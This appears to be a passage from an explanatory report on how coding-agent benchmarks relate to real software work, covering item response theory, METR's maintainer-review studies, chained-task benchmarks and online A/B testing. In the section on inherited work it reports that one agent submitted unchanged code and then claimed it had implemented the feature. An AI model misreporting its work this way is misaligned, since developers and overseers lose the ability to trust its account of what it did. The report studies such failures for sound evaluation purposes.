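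An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. A computer starts with rough estimates of every agent's ability and every task's difficulty, then adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible.

The model lets us estimate an agent's success rate on a type of task it hasn't attempted. The agent from the start of this section solves 90% of easy tasks, for odds of 9 to 1, and 40% of hard ones, for odds of 2 to 3. Its odds are 13.5 times as high on easy tasks, and in this model that ratio is the same for every agent. Suppose a newer agent has attempted only hard tasks and solves 70% of them, for odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying by 13.5 gives odds of 31.5 to 1 on easy tasks, or a success rate of about 97%. The two agents can now be compared on any mixture of easy and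 hard tasks.

Item response theory makes better use of old agents and common tasks, but it still needs one or the other to connect the batches. If no agent has attempted tasks from both batches and the batches have no tasks in common, the scores are equally consistent with better agents on harder tasks and with no change in either, because adding the same amount to every new agent's ability and every new task's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

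It also assumes that one number can describe an agent's ability, so that a task that is harder for one agent is harder for all of them. Grok 4.5's fall from second to fourth on Terminal-Bench suggests that this is only approximately true, though chance may have contributed. Memorization violates the assumption more seriously, because it makes tasks easy only for the agents whose models have memorized them. Broken tasks whose tests reject correct work cause a different error. The statistical model rates such a task as extremely hard, so an agent that passes by guessing the right function name gets credit for exceptional ability.

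Analysts can look for these problems by finding tasks that weak agents pass and strong agents fail. They need every agent's result on every task. Cursor publishes only averages for CursorBench, so outsiders can't fit this kind of model to its scores.

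## How well do scores on rewound tasks predict results in real work?

A rewound task leaves out much of ordinary work, so an agent that resolves 70% of a benchmark's tasks won't necessarily resolve 70% of developers' requests. This is true even if the tasks are new, the repository contains no leaked answers and the tests are fair.

### What every rewound task leaves out

A rewound task starts from code that developers have written, reviewed and merged. The agent gets one request, can't ask anyone about it, and has to pass tests based on what one developer did. This is still true when old tasks are replaced with new ones.

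In the shop example, a developer who reads the issue about "1,200.00" might ask whether the shop also wants to accept "1.200,00", the German format. The answer affects the fix, because deleting the comma would turn the German price into 1.20. An agent in a benchmark can't get an answer, and if it stops to ask, it submits no patch and fails. To pass, its patch must satisfy tests based on whatever the original developer decided.

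For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside JetBrains' programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three messages from the user. In these longer sessions, people also asked questions about the code, planned work, requested reviews and had the agent run things, often switching between these activities. Three public collections of long sessions showed quite different patterns, so Titov recommends that benchmark developers state which kind of use their benchmark is meant to represent.

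More messages don't necessarily make the work harder. In a pilot on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Titov had agents solve each task in several steps instead of one. The cost roughly doubled, but the share of tasks resolved didn't change consistently. The steps still led to a goal fixed in advance, so the pilot doesn't cover users who change their minds halfway.

Some benchmarks, such as Harvest and CursorBench, use requests that developers actually typed. According to Anthropic, one CursorBench task is an error report with the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the task tests whether the model challenges them. But Harvest allows only one request per task.

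### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether a project's maintainers would accept patches that models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people.

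The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them years earlier. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards change, so METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. Together, these two gaps imply the following averages:

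| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | about 58% |
| The maintainers would also merge it | about 23% |
| The merge rate after dividing by 0.68 | about 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after the adjustment. The gap is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because those margins leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline is based on 47 patches, so its true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

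The maintainers' reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and not fixing the reported problem. Better tests might have caught the last two, but style and fit with the rest of the project are harder to test automatically.

The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the review. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit their patches after getting comments, and the human patches in the study had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

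Other unrealistic conditions could have biased the results in either direction. The maintainers reviewed old code without their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so some of that difference may reflect the reviewer's strictness. Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates from one model to the next, but this result is weak and largely disappears when only the best model of each period counts.

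An earlier METR study suggests that code may still need work after it passes the tests. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches in detail, and none was ready to merge.

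Only four of those 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four. The agent therefore did a good part of the work, but none of its patches was usable without changes. Both projects have unusually high standards, so a small company with looser rules might have accepted more.

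The models in these two studies are all more than a year old. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests current models against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for each task. An agent gets partial credit for meeting some of the criteria but scores zero if it fails one that would block a merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The older Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which grades solutions only by running tests.

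The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stricter grading lowers scores. It does suggest that models with almost nothing left to gain on an older test-based benchmark still have difficulty meeting maintainers' standards. The agents in FrontierCode also get the project's rules on testing and style, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes as the context a human contributor would have. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure these products.

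### Carrying the agent's own code forward

In a real project, an agent's change becomes part of the code it works on next. A rewound benchmark usually discards the change and starts the next task from the developers' version. An agent can therefore write something that barely works without having to build on it.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first presented as EvoClaw, removes this reset. It divides parts of the history of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a group of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. The agent gets the requirements for each milestone after finishing its prerequisites, and it keeps working in the same copy of the code. After each milestone, the test harness copies the code into a separate container and runs the tests there.

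SWE-Milestone's main score gives partial credit:

recall = required tests fixed / all required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent fixes eight of a milestone's ten fail-to-pass tests but breaks seven other tests, its recall is 0.8, its precision is 9/16 and its score is about 66%. It would score zero under SWE-bench's rule.

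When agents started each milestone from the developers' code, leading models scored above 80%. When they had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no model fully resolved more than 13.37% of the milestones. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but they also broke existing ones, and the damage accumulated.

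A drop like this can happen even if agents don't get worse as they go. Suppose an agent makes each change correctly 90% of the time and never repairs its mistakes. After ten changes, the chance that everything still works is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, found smaller drops with SWE-STEPS, a benchmark that gives agents chains of 3 to 11 pull requests. They ran five models on 80 pull requests in three setups. The first reset the code to the developers' version after each pull request. The second carried over the agent's code and its memory of the conversation. The third gave the agent all the requirements at the start in one long document.

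| Model | Reset each time | One request after another | All requirements at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Scores drop by 7.5 to 22.5 points from the first column to the second, and bad code doesn't explain all of the drop. In 20 of the 45 classified failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent had gone back to an earlier request. For example, when asked to fix a fault in how pandas reads nested data, it saw test results from a previous pull request and started implementing that pull request again. The team used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to classify the failures, so the exact count is uncertain. An agent that started each request with no memory of earlier ones would probably make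 this mistake less often.

### Bad code or unrepaired faults?

A low score late in a chain of tasks can mean that the later tasks are harder, that the agent's earlier code is hard to build on, or that an old fault is still there. To separate these explanations, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. The agent started with a fresh memory both times. The benchmark has 100 sequences of three changes, and they tested five coding systems with two models each.

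The agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. In about two thirds of cases, the agent's own code was failing some of those earlier tests before the new task began, and the agent almost never repaired it.

One sequence came from a Python library that reads patches. The agent first had to make the library accept a patch as a string, and its code lost the line endings when it split the string. In the next task, the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

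When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' (57.0% and 54.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Working code written by agents therefore doesn't seem especially hard for them to build on, at least over three changes.

The earlier tests were hidden from the agents, so they couldn't see what they had broken. Most teams run their tests after every change and would send a failure back to the agent, so chain benchmarks that hide the tests probably overstate the loss for those teams. In SWE-STEPS, the agents got the test errors back and had up to three rounds of work on each request, which may be one reason its drops were smaller than SWE-Milestone's.

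### Taking over unfinished work

Agents also inherit work from other agents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave the resulting code to a different agent with the original request and didn't mention the earlier attempt. Most cases came from DeepSWE, whose specially written tasks normally have the same clean start as rewound ones:

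| Agent | Clean start | Start from another agent's work | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 |

The inherited code was often nearly right, and the median case passed 98.4% of the tests. But agents tended to treat it as correct. In 59% to 88% of their failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked over the inherited changes, ran the project's visible tests, submitted without editing any files, and then reported that it had implemented the feature.

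The ranking also changed, with Qwen last when agents started from scratch and second when they continued inherited work. A company that expects agents to take over from one another could therefore choose the wrong agent if it relied on an ordinary benchmark.

These drops are probably larger than a careful team would see, because every case contained a fault and nobody told the agent to look for one. A developer handing over unfinished work would often say that it isn't working yet. Agents also make the opposite mistake in FixedBench, another benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, where they often make unnecessary changes even though the reported bug has already been fixed. Rewound tasks can't test for this, because their builders only choose requests that led to a change.

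### Why chains are harder to repeat

When agents carry their code forward from one task to the next, the evaluation loses much of the repeatability that makes rewinding useful. All agents start the first task with the same code, but by the second each has its own version, and the versions drift further apart with every change. If one agent passes the fifth task and another fails it, the cause may be something either agent did in the first. Rerunning the same agent can also produce different code and a different result.

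Chains also provide fewer independent results, which is why SWE-Milestone's margin of error is about 30 points. The fall from above 80% to 38% is larger than this margin, but most gaps between models are much smaller. One full run costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, so repeating it often enough to rank models with similar scores would be expensive.

The tests can become less fair as the agent moves from task to task. They come from the developers' history, so they may call a function that the developers added two tasks earlier but the agent wrote under another name. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or functions that took different inputs. The harm to the new task remained when they looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results, so mismatched names don't fully explain it.

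Saving the intermediate code restores some repeatability. Li and colleagues store each flawed starting point so that every agent they test gets the same one. But another agent produced those flaws, and an agent may handle its own differently. Pan and colleagues' paired runs keep the agent's own code and still give each later task a fixed point of comparison, but they require nearly twice as many runs.

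### Do offline scores agree with online results?

None of these benchmarks involves live users. A direct check would be to rank a group of agents by their offline scores and again by how they do with real users, then compare the two rankings. Few such comparisons have been published.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) evaluates a related product, tools that review code and comment on possible faults, both offline and online. The offline part uses 50 pull requests for which experts listed the real problems. The online part covers more than 500,000 pull requests, and a comment counts as useful if the pull request's author acted on it.

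The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worth making. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On F1, which also reflects how many of the real problems a tool found, the correlation was −0.05.

The p-value given for the first correlation (0.019) implies that it was calculated from about 11 tools. With so few, the true correlation for precision could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9, and the one for F1 could be as high as about 0.55. The results show that agreement can depend on the choice of measure, but they don't establish how well offline scores predict results in real work for agents that write code.

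Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, told Anthropic that scores on public benchmarks no longer matched developers' reception of new models, and that his team built CursorBench in response. Anthropic published his account as a customer story after its own model had set a record on CursorBench, so the company isn't a neutral source. According to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*, Cursor uses live experiments to catch cases where the automatic score and developers' satisfaction differ, so it apparently doesn't consider even its own offline benchmark sufficient.

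A randomised trial by METR in early 2025 found a wider mismatch. Experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that part of the mismatch may arise because code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers. Agents have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of whether they save time today, but it does show that a tool can have a respectable offline score without benefiting the people who use it.

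### What an A/B test can detect, and what a replay can

An A/B test can show that users abandon a new version because it is slow, asks too many questions or rewrites more of a file than they wanted. It includes vague requests, long conversations and half-finished code in the proportions found in real use. It also reveals faults in the live service, such as a search tool that fails under heavy use. A replay of recorded tasks misses most of this because it has no live users.

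However, users can only react to what they notice. An agent described earlier fixed the shop's comma problem but turned every refund into a charge. If nobody issued a refund that week, the developer would probably keep the patch, and it would count as a success in an A/B test. A replay with a refund test would reveal the fault in seconds.

A replay can also give two agents the same task. An A/B test sends each request to only one version, so it needs many requests to even out the differences between them. Suppose users keep 60% of the current agent's changes and would keep 61% of a new version's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a company would need about 37,500 requests for each version. It would need more if the same people made many of the requests.

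Developers may also give harder work to a better version of the agent, so the share of its changes they keep could stay the same or even fall. Recorded tasks don't get harder as the agent improves.

When the two methods disagree, knowing which score is lower helps locate the problem. *CodeReviewBench* interprets a low offline score as a sign that a tool misses real faults, and a low online score as a sign that it finds them but developers don't respond. With some caution, the same reasoning applies to coding agents. If an agent does well on recorded tasks but badly with users, its developers might look first at its speed, its explanations and how it handles unclear requests. If it does well with users but badly on recorded tasks, they should check for unfair tests and for mistakes that users haven't noticed yet.
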